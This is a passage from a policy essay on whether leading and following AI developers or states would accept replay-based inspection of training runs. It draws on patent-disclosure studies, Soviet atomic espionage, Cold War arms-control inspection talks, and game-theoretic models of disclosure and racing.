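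Leaders also learn from followers. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, found prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Chinese companies have often published weights and detailed technical reports, so an American rival can learn a good deal from them without inspecting anything. This supports the assumption that a leak from the follower would save the leader little, at least for followers that publish their best work.

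In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, with secrets that could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute. But he thought their security was so poor that they would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. When that period ended in mid-2026, the American lead was a matter of months. This fits the forecast, but leaks have not been shown to be the cause. The thefts from OpenAI and Google that Toner describes predate the forecast, and the public record since then contains far more evidence of distillation than of stolen breakthroughs. China may have stayed close largely through its own research, in which case the secrets were worth less than Aschenbrenner thought.

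The other routes may now be narrowing. 祁 describes American companies trying to limit the spread of their models' abilities, which would force followers to rely more on their own compute, data and methods. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, spies and returning staff. Closing those channels would make a slowdown safer for the leader. It would also make a leak from replay more valuable to the follower, who would have fewer other ways to learn the same thing, so a leader with tight security has more to lose from an inspection than one whose secrets have already spread.

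### Evidence from forced and stolen disclosure

No one has measured what a follower gains from an AI inspection, but a change in American patent law was a large experiment in compulsory disclosure. The patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent. Under a law that took effect in late 2000, it began publishing most of them 18 months after filing. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the change did not affect. The law brought disclosure forward by about two years. Later inventors then cited the American patents more often and sooner, and there were signs that firms duplicated less of each other's research. Listed companies whose exposure to long delays had been one standard deviation higher raised their research spending by 4 percent.

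This suggests that forced disclosure can speed up a whole field, but it doesn't show how the gains were divided. *The Innovation Consequences of Mandatory Patent Disclosures* (Kim and Valentine, 2021) examined the same law and found that innovation increased at firms whose rivals disclosed more and decreased at firms that disclosed more themselves. This resembles the asymmetry in the argument about replay. The loss from a leak could be greater, because a patent holder can sue anyone who copies the invention, whereas an American AI company has little recourse against a Chinese rival that learns its training recipe. But a published patent reaches every competitor at once, while a replay should reach only a few inspectors, if any.

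Where firms locate also shows how much they fear leaks. Companies in the same industry often cluster, which lets them share suppliers, workers and ideas. Shaver and Flyer (2000), in *Agglomeration Economies, Firm Heterogeneity, and Foreign Direct Investment in the United States*, argued that the strongest firms gain least from clustering and give away the most. The locations and survival of new factories that foreign companies built in the United States fitted this argument. Stronger firms tended to avoid clusters and weaker ones to join them.

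The leading AI companies do not behave this way. They would scatter if they did, but several are in or near San Francisco, where Aschenbrenner complained that one could pick up secrets at parties. Presumably they accept the leakage because being there gives them access to skilled staff. So the leading firms will tolerate a substantial flow of secrets to domestic competitors when they get something valuable in return, though this is weak evidence of how much leakage a government would tolerate to a rival state.

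The Soviet atomic bomb project is the closest precedent for disclosure between rival states, and it has the best-known estimates of time saved. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that spies passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, though less than 0.1 percent of the project's employees were spies. Two spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

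The historian David Holloway judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help, so by his estimate spying cut two to three years from a lag of six or seven, or between a third and a half. His figure seems to be an informed guess. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked and reworked what they received so laboriously. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sides with Holloway, arguing that it's usually easier to check a design than to invent one.

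If a leak shortened an AI follower's lag by the same proportion, a six-month lag would shrink by two or three months. This figure is unreliable, because a bomb needed years of industrial construction, while a training method needs only chips that the follower may already own. The circumstances of the Soviet case are a better guide. Holloway thought that Soviet scientists could use the stolen material because they were already so advanced, and the best Chinese AI developers are at least as close to their American rivals as the Soviets were. The stolen plutonium design also let Soviet engineers make do with poorer uranium ore after the Western allies had bought up the best. Efficient training methods could similarly make export controls on chips less effective.

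Some of the most useful information was a general outline of the work. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that left out the most sensitive details. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought those details were what mattered. Critics thought the outline would save a rival more time, and Gordin considers them more right than wrong. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve, and its omissions suggested that some approaches probably didn't work. A list of declared training runs might help a follower in a similar way, even if every method stayed hidden.

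Gordin accepts that espionage at least spared the Soviet Union much uncertainty. Soviet scientists had to consider that the documents might be American disinformation, which is partly why a second source for the bomb design was so valuable. A follower that obtained a recipe from a replay would not have this worry, because the inspection would already have shown that the recipe was genuine.

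## What followers hide, and when leaders want to be seen

An inspection can reveal the developer's position, such as how far along it is, as well as its recipe. A rival can act on position information without copying anything. It can speed up or give up, tighten an export ban, or choose a target. A follower may fear these reactions more than the leader does, and a leader may sometimes welcome them. The worked example valued the follower's secrecy at a tenth of the leader's because it counted only the months that a leaked method would save.

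### What a follower has to hide

Many followers would rather not show how weak they are. A company that has told investors it is catching up may have runs that keep failing, or half as many working chips as outsiders assume. The declared dates, restarts and chip counts would expose much of this and could also reveal a bottleneck. If a follower's runs kept stalling for lack of fast memory, the leader's government would know which component to restrict next.

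Some followers may own chips they are not supposed to have, such as smuggled American ones. A follower that trained on these chips would have to admit it or declare other hardware, and a false declaration might make an otherwise honest run fail a tight comparison with its replay. So the follower could have good reason to refuse inspection even if the run broke none of the rules the inspection was meant to check.

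An inspector might recognise that a competitor's model wrote some of the training data, and the competitor could then close accounts, sue or ask for sanctions. A replay could therefore provide proof for complaints like Anthropic's about distillation.

If inspectors visit the data centre, they also learn where it is, how it gets its power and how well it is guarded. This matters if a rival might attack a project before it succeeds, and it probably matters most to a follower whose best chips are all at one or two sites.

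A follower may also have a method worth copying. Suppose only the follower knew how to halve the compute needed for training, a gain of about 3.6 months at the pace of progress used earlier. If a leak was 20 percent likely, the follower's expected loss would be 0.2 × 3.6 × 10 = 7.2. That is more than the leader's expected loss of 6 in the worked example, and more than the 4 that verified restraint is worth. The leader could also use the method on far more chips than the follower has. This reasoning applies only to methods the follower has not published.

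### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a state may refuse inspection even when it is willing to keep to the rules. In their model, one state could build a new weapon in secret, while a second watches and can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming itself. Both would be better off if the first state held back, so the second offers it a better settlement in return for restraint and threatens to withdraw the offer if it detects cheating.

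Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps its promise when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds before the other side can react, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value that the agreement creates, *G* is the gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. With invented values of 0.2 for λ, 10 for *S*, 30 for *G* and 1 for *k*, cheating brings an expected gain of 5, and the agreement holds if τ is at least 37.5 percent.

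Suppose an arms agreement needs at least a 37.5 percent chance of detecting violations. If satellites and spies already provide that, the two states need no inspections. Otherwise, one state has to let in the other's inspectors, who will see more than weapons. They may notice where the defences are thin, which improves the watching state's prospects in a conflict. Beyond some level of access, the watching state would do better to use what it had learned than to keep the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this, so it will accept only access below that level. If the most access it can safely give produces a 50 percent chance of detection, any level between 37.5 and 50 percent will work. But if the safe maximum produces only 30 percent, no agreement is possible, although both states would prefer one to an arms race.

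In Coe and Vaynman's model, only this conflict between transparency and security rules out an agreement. Without it, some level of inspection would always be enough, however tempting cheating was.

This reasoning depends on which other secrets lie close to what inspectors have to see, not on which state is ahead. A commercial data centre in a country with a free press probably has few such secrets nearby, whereas one that also trains models for the army or the intelligence services has many. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman think this limit made sense, because access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets.

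Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had also successfully hidden such work before, and outsiders learned about most of the biological programme only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. The United States therefore could not rely on satellites and spies, and wanted inspectors to be able to go anywhere.

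At the same time, the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office had the job of concealing the weapons programmes, so inspectors needed to question its staff, but it also protected Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving the inspectors what they wanted would endanger the regime.

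Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting the regime, but the United States kept demanding more access and invaded in 2003. A survey group then searched the country at modest cost and found that the programmes had ended. Inspectors could have established this before the war if Iraq had been able to let them in safely.

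Iraq was much weaker than the United States and was not protecting any technology that the United States lacked. A follower in AI could end up in a similar position. If it refused inspection to hide smuggled chips, the leader might wrongly conclude that it was hiding a forbidden run. The stakes would usually be lower, since Saddam feared for his life and a follower would mostly be risking sanctions. But embarrassment alone can be enough to make a state resist inspection. Britain opposed inspections between the world wars partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

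### When a leader gains from being seen

Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never helps the inspected side, because a state would reveal any helpful information anyway. That is reasonable for a navy, which can parade its new ships. A developer with a powerful but unreleased model has more trouble showing its strength, because such claims are easy to make and rivals may not believe them. A replay could help prove that the training run happened.

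Whether the leader would want to prove its progress depends on how the rival would react. In Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2021), two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and a firm can prove that it has made its first without revealing how. A rival that hasn't made one yet is discouraged by the news and does less research, while a rival that already has one learns that the race is close and does more. Solving Kocourek's equations for the simplest case, in which both firms know everything and don't discount future profits, shows that knowing the other firm has a breakthrough makes a rival without one cut its effort by about 30 percent and a rival with one raise its effort by about 75 percent.

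A firm announces a breakthrough at once only if research is so hard that its rival will probably be stuck for a long time. If research is easy, both firms stay silent. If it is moderately hard, each hopes the other will announce first, because the firm that announces gives away its position and never learns its rival's. Kocourek also found that firms do better when they can choose whether to disclose than when disclosure is impossible or compulsory. A leader that likes to announce its successes may therefore still object to an inspection whose timing it doesn't control.

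Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites two newer papers on the same effect. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when news of progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that discourage rivals by revealing a wider lead but encourage them by revealing that the goal is achievable. They find that firms disclose these milestones when the discouragement is stronger.

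Knowing that something is achievable can help a rival even without any details. In Song and Zhao's *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2018), two firms don't know whether the first stage of a project can be solved. A firm that solves it early publishes the solution and takes the credit. A firm that solves it later keeps quiet, hoping that its rival will conclude the problem is impossible and quit. An AI leader might similarly prefer its rivals to keep thinking that a promising method had failed, and a list of its declared runs could reveal that the method works.

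An inspection can give a rival both this kind of news and technical help. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, separates the two. Disclosure signals that the leader is committed to the project, which may persuade the follower to quit, but it also lets the follower close a share *s* of the gap between their results. Suppose *s* is 0.25 and the follower's own result scores 0.5. If the leader reveals a result of 0.6, the follower rises to 0.525, and if it reveals 0.9, the follower rises to 0.6. When competition is weak and development costs are moderate, the leader may therefore reveal fairly good results and hide very good ones, and it hides more as *s* increases. A sealed replay machine is in effect an attempt to bring *s* close to zero while keeping the signal.

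Drug companies provide some evidence about real firms. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) used data on individual clinical trials to test whether a competitor's interim success deters or encourages investment, and found that some disclosures did deter it. Kao (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that a firm became 13 percent less likely to report its own trial results after a competitor's drug won approval. Falling behind may make a firm more secretive, though a drug company that hides a disappointing trial is also protecting sales.

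### When being seen speeds up the rival

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped people fix the software, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model capable of finding the flaws. A week later OpenAI expanded its own programme for cyber defenders, which had existed since February. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The evidence is better for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. OpenAI itself reported that it started work on the problem within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

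Ding models a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. The laboratory may or may not be advanced, meaning that it has reached a technical milestone. A warning proves the danger without revealing whether the laboratory is advanced, and the laboratory benefits because defenders can then act. But a rival also sees the warning and may accelerate its own research, which hurts an advanced laboratory more because it has a lead to lose.

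Advanced laboratories make dangerous findings more often, so the rival treats a warning as a sign of progress. The rival accelerates only if it thinks the laboratory is likely enough to be advanced.

Suppose the rival's acceleration causes a loss of 2 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other. A warning brings a benefit of 1, and the burden of preparing it is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 4. Advanced laboratories make 60 percent of dangerous findings, and the rival is willing to accelerate if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced.

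If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. A warning would then mean a 60 percent chance that the laboratory was advanced, so the rival would want to accelerate after all. If the rival always accelerated, no laboratory would gain from a warning. The rival must therefore accelerate some of the time, with a probability *x*. An advanced laboratory then issues a warning if preparing it costs less than 1 − 2*x*, and any other laboratory if it costs less than 1 − *x*. The rival is willing to mix its responses only if exactly half of all warnings come from advanced laboratories:

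0.6 × (1 − 2*x*) = 0.4 × (1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.25.

The rival accelerates after 25 percent of warnings. Advanced laboratories report (1 − 0.5)/4 = 12.5 percent of their dangerous findings, and the others report (1 − 0.25)/4 = 18.75 percent. (With these numbers nobody might warn at all, if every laboratory expected the rival to treat any warning as proof of progress. Ding argues that this silence would be less stable.)

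Ding also considers compulsory reports, which are closer to replay inspection because a developer under inspection can't choose which segments to show. When laboratories can hide findings, the rival discounts the warnings it sees, because advanced laboratories are more likely to stay silent. When laboratories must report every finding, the rival has no reason to discount them, so it puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 60 percent and always accelerates. An advanced laboratory then loses 2 on every finding for a benefit of 1, while any other laboratory breaks even, before subtracting the expense of the report. Disclosure therefore hurts the leader more, even though no method has leaked.

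Adding a confidential channel greatly changes the result. The channel in the table reaches slightly fewer defenders, so a private report brings a benefit of 0.9 instead of 1.

| Reporting rule | Advanced laboratories report | Others report | Rival accelerates after a public report | Dangerous findings that speed up the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only | 12.5% | 18.75% | 25% | 3.75% |
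| Voluntary, public or confidential | 22.5% | 23.75% | 5% | 0.95% |
| Compulsory and public | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compulsory and confidential | 100% | 100% | No public reports | 0% |

Replay by a domestic regulator that keeps developers' declarations secret would resemble the last row. If two states inspected each other directly, the result might be closer to compulsory public reports, because the rival would receive the leader's declarations.

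There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. First, Ding's warnings prove that the technology is dangerous, which makes the rival somewhat less willing to rush. A successful replay proves only that the leader trained its model as it said, so it might not have this effect, although news that the leader is keeping to agreed limits could also calm the rival. Second, the rival learns little from silence in Ding's model, because most laboratories have nothing to report or find reporting too burdensome. A leader that publicly refused to join an inspection scheme would be much more conspicuous, and its rival might assume the worst and accelerate anyway.

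### Races in which a disaster would hurt both sides

A state that learns its rival's position may also change how much risk it takes. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that each divide their effort between safety and performance. A state's performance *k* is its capability minus its investment in safety, and its chance of winning is

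e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *k*₁ is its own performance and *k*₂ its rival's. The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, that is, how far a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. If the winner has neglected safety, the technology may cause a disaster that harms both states.

In a decisive race, with *m* at 10, a state that is level with its rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent by giving up 0.1 of safety. If it is 0.5 behind, the same cut raises its chance only from 0.7 to 1.8 percent, which is hardly worth the added risk of a disaster. With *m* at 2, even the level state would gain only 5 percentage points.

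The race therefore becomes safer if the states learn that they are far apart, and more dangerous if they learn that they are close. On balance, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except when the race is highly decisive. They also mention a case in which not knowing that a follower was weak did harm. The United States rushed the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. A weak follower might thus gain something from being seen, if the leader then felt able to slow down.

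People in laboratory experiments also react to being ahead or behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their risk of a setback. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent nor participants' general attitude to risk made a significant difference. But in an exploratory analysis, they found that participants who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often and those who were ahead chose it less.

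The effect of position was statistically fragile. The opponent's last move was a better predictor, and participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it. An inspection might show a follower both that it was behind and that the leader was being careful. If states behaved like these participants, which is a big assumption, the follower might be more reassured by the leader's care than alarmed at being behind.

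In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but a capable and very hostile follower may use it sooner. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes that the leader could share other discoveries in return for the follower's restraint. When the rewards of being first are high, this works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large.

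The leader may even stop while the follower keeps racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two states that can race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, or pause. The outcome depends on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Depending on these values, both states pause, both race, or each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. In a fourth case, which they call "Subversion", the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

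Suppose, for example, that the leader has a 95 percent chance of winning if both states race or both pause, and an 80 percent chance if it pauses alone. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0, and a catastrophe −*C*.

- If the follower races, the leader gets 0.95 × 0.85 − 0.15*C* by racing and 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.15*C* by pausing. It does better to pause if *C* is above about 0.06.
- If the leader pauses, the follower gets 0.2 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 0.15*C* by racing and 0.05 by pausing. It does better to race unless *C* is above 4.

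So if a catastrophe were as bad as victory is good, the leader would pause and the follower would not. These odds are invented, and a leader only a few months ahead would have a smaller margin. But in this case, only the follower has a run to hide. The leader has little to lose from showing that it has stopped, and would badly want to see what the follower is doing.

The leader may also need to be seen to stop. According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't monitor each other well, the race turns into a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping another will give up first. Proof that the leader has stopped could end this war of attrition.

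### Which side has more to lose

In the worked example, suppose that proof of the leader's position discouraged the follower, and that this was worth 0.3 months, or 3 units, to the leader. The leader's net would rise from −2 to +1, so the leader would accept. Now suppose that inspection exposed the follower's smuggled chips, and that stricter enforcement then set the follower back a month, or 10 units. The follower's net would fall from +3.4 to −6.6, so the follower would refuse.

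With a lead of three to eight months, the leader probably can't count on discouraging followers. A follower that close has good reason to hurry, as in Kocourek's race between two firms that have both made a breakthrough. A lead of several years might persuade a company to spend its money on something else, but a government that considers AI vital to its security is less likely to give up and, if hostile enough, may gamble instead.

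The lead in months is also an imperfect guide to whether the follower can overtake. Ding assumes that it can, and notes that the effect would reverse if the lead were insurmountable, because news of progress would then discourage the rival and give advanced laboratories a reason to publicise it. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could be six months behind and still have little hope of getting in front. If all its chips were already in use, it might not be able to react to the news at all. Ding allows for something like this in an extension of the model, where accelerating is harder for rivals with less spare compute. So a leader has most to fear from being seen by a follower that is close behind and has either spare compute or a government that can commandeer some.

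What each side wants to hide also depends on how long it expects the advantage of being first to last. A patent race ends when someone wins, and it is dangerous for a leader to be seen with a narrow lead shortly before the finish. Kocourek cites work by Johannes Hörner on races that never end, in which the firm in front earns more for as long as it stays there. Competition in such a race isn't always fiercest when the firms are close. AI development has looked more like an endless race so far, but a leader who expects superintelligence within two years will act as if the finish were near and want to hide how close the follower is. A follower who expects a long contest would care much more about its supply of chips than about a few weeks of warning, because it might permanently lose a smuggling route that an inspection exposed.

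## How leaders and followers treated inspection in arms control

In the first decades of nuclear arms control, the United States led in military technology and kept asking for inspectors, while the Soviet Union was behind and kept refusing them. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if disclosure harms the leader more. When the Soviet Union began to agree to inspections in the 1980s, the United States became less sure that it wanted them.

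### The American monopoly

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a board of five consultants worked out how it might safely give up that monopoly. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. The consultants had little faith in inspection alone, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make bomb material, and an inspector would have to guess what the owner intended. If only the authority could run such plants, any such plant run by a nation would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

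The international atomic authority proposed in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* would need American knowledge. The report divided the American nuclear monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. Even pure theory would help a rival rule out approaches that didn't work, settle parts of the design and work on several steps at once. But sharing it would not transfer any bombs, uranium or factories, or the experience of running the factories, so the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway. An AI leader with far more chips than its rival could make a similar argument about a leaked recipe.

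Disclosure would come in four steps. Delegates to the United Nations would first receive the theory they needed to judge the plan. Once governments had set up the authority, it would receive most of the remaining science. It would receive the industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants. Finally, when it took over research on explosives, it would learn how to build the bomb.

A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, oversaw the consultants and estimated how much time the first disclosures would save a country trying to build a bomb. A country able to build one in five years might save as much as one year, and a slower one would save very little. The committee seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could do it in five years. The Soviet Union took only four, counting from the start of its crash programme in August 1945. Because of its spies,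 it would probably also have learned less from the first disclosures than the committee feared.

The consultants had not wanted to write these stages into the plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history prepared for Congress, reports that they thought it bad tactics to imply distrust of other countries and gave in only because Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, a committee member who had run American wartime research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Giving up the monopoly in one step would therefore leave the Soviet Union stronger. Acheson saw the first stage as a test of good faith, after which the United States could stop if others weren't cooperating.

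President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, and Baruch made it tougher. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech to the UN's atomic energy commission on June 14, he demanded free access for the authority's staff and punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate system of control was working. Until the treaty was ratified, the United States would disclose only what delegates needed to understand the proposal.

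Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls afterwards. He said inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty, and he called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". The Soviet Union later offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but Wu reports that most of the commission found the Soviet proposals contained almost nothing for detecting hidden ones.

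The stages made the plan safer for the leader and worse for the follower. The authority's first task would have been to survey and control raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits at the outset, in return for an American promise to disarm at an unspecified later date. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet negotiators replied that talks could not be fair while one side could use its monopoly to coerce the others.

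In December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the proposals, and the talks petered out in 1949.

The Soviet archives suggest that Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan because he wanted his own bomb, rather than to hide Soviet weakness. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway doubts that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. If that is right, even the most lenient inspection terms would not have secured Soviet agreement.

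Some Soviet objections were also tactical. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within a month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Three inspections or seven

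By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, but their stockpiles were very different in size. In American Heritage's *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass*, Sergei Khrushchev, son of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, puts the Soviet stockpile in 1956 at 426 warheads and the American one at nearly eleven times as many. In 1955 his father had rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal to let each side fly over the other's territory. Nikita Khrushchev feared that the flights would show how weak the Soviet Union was and tempt the Americans to strike first. His son writes that he opposed inspections in later years for the same reason.

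That fear shaped the talks on banning nuclear tests, which began in 1958. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that the Americans usually asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later asked for between eight and ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviets usually offered three, except during a period after late 1961 when they refused any. By early 1963, according to Daley, the Americans were asking for seven and Khrushchev was offering three.

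Neither number came from a calculation of what would catch a cheat. The original American figure implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If five of those were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, seven visits would have a 31 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits would have a 14 percent chance. Real inspectors would do better because they would go to the most suspicious sites. Still, a government that found 14 percent intolerable would be unlikely to accept 31 percent unless it was relying mainly on fear of being caught to deter cheating. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that officials in Washington disagreed about the right number.

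The inspections would have applied to both countries, and the United States, which was ahead, wanted more of them. One reason is that the two countries had different things to lose. Eisenhower hoped that inspectors would help open up Soviet society, and Khrushchev disliked them for the same reason. He complained of spies, and in his memoirs, quoted by Burr and Montford, he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Soviet inspectors visiting Nevada would have learned less about the American position, because much of it was already in American newspapers.

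The Americans were also careful about which weapon secrets they gave away. Time's *Russia* reports that, in one plan for joint research, they agreed to let Soviet scientists examine early bombs of the Hiroshima type. The Soviets had already built hydrogen bombs, so they had little left to learn from these. American military leaders were far more guarded about their newer work, and wanted to keep testing to stay ahead.

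On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the American and British envoys saw no use in arguing and settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspections. Underground testing continued. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev by then also wanted a treaty quickly because he hoped to isolate China. A compromise of five inspections might not have saved the full ban, because the two sides had not agreed on how an inspection would work and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could probably have blocked the treaty in the Senate.

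### When Moscow said yes

For decades American negotiators could demand intrusive inspection without thinking hard about Soviet inspectors in American factories, because Moscow was sure to refuse. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, refusal was no longer certain. In 1987 the two countries were negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which would eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had more of these missiles, but the United States was ahead in electronics and stealth aircraft.

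The Americans had demanded short-notice inspections of suspect sites, which became known as "anywhere, anytime" inspections. Soviet negotiators then said they could accept very intrusive inspection if it also covered American bases abroad and private American plants. Intelligence agencies and weapons companies faced the prospect of Soviet officers walking through buildings unrelated to the missiles under negotiation. In August 1987 the Reagan administration dropped the demand.

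It had other reasons too. The two sides had just agreed to give up these missiles entirely, so a single one found anywhere would prove a violation, and verification could be somewhat looser. American lawyers worried about searches of private property, and allies would have had to admit Soviet inspectors to bases on their soil. But secrecy was clearly one of the reasons. The final treaty allowed short-notice visits only at listed sites, with 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10, and none after 13 years. Each side could also keep inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. In *Dual Use Deception*, a study of how technology affects arms control, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write that officials on both sides had feared inspectors would use their visits to observe other weapons and plants. Ending the inspections after a fixed period limited that danger.

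The same administration had already resisted inspection in space. Any spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so a ban on anti-satellite weapons would have required close inspection of ordinary satellites. In 1984 the administration told Congress that information disclosed in such inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". American officials kept calling for on-site inspection in later talks, although they were unwilling to accept the risk of being inspected themselves.

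So American enthusiasm for inspection in 1946 and 1963 is weaker evidence than it looks. A country risks little by demanding inspection when its rival is certain to refuse, and the refusal makes the rival look as if it has something to hide. The best evidence of what a leader will accept is what it does after its rival agrees. In 1987, the United States accepted a great deal of inspection, but much less than it had asked for.

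### Drug factories and centrifuges

Commercial secrets mattered more in the talks on biological weapons. The 1972 convention banned these weapons but provided no inspectors, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. Under the draft, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States had the leading biotechnology industry and the largest biodefence programme. In July 2001 its negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, telling the other delegations that it would do little to catch violators and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had campaigned against routine visits because they feared that a trained observer could learn a valuable manufacturing process by walking through a plant.

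The American refusal is probably the closest precedent for a leader that rejects replay inspection to protect its firms' methods. But Britain and other European countries with large drug industries were prepared to accept the protocol, so having valuable trade secrets did not make refusal inevitable. The Bush administration was also sceptical of multilateral treaties in general, and Daley adds that the negotiators were divided over biodefence and export controls. The Americans thought the benefit was small too, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and a few visits might not show which. In the terms of the earlier worked example, verified restraint was worth little to the United States, so even modest harm from lost secrets could have been enough to make it refuse.

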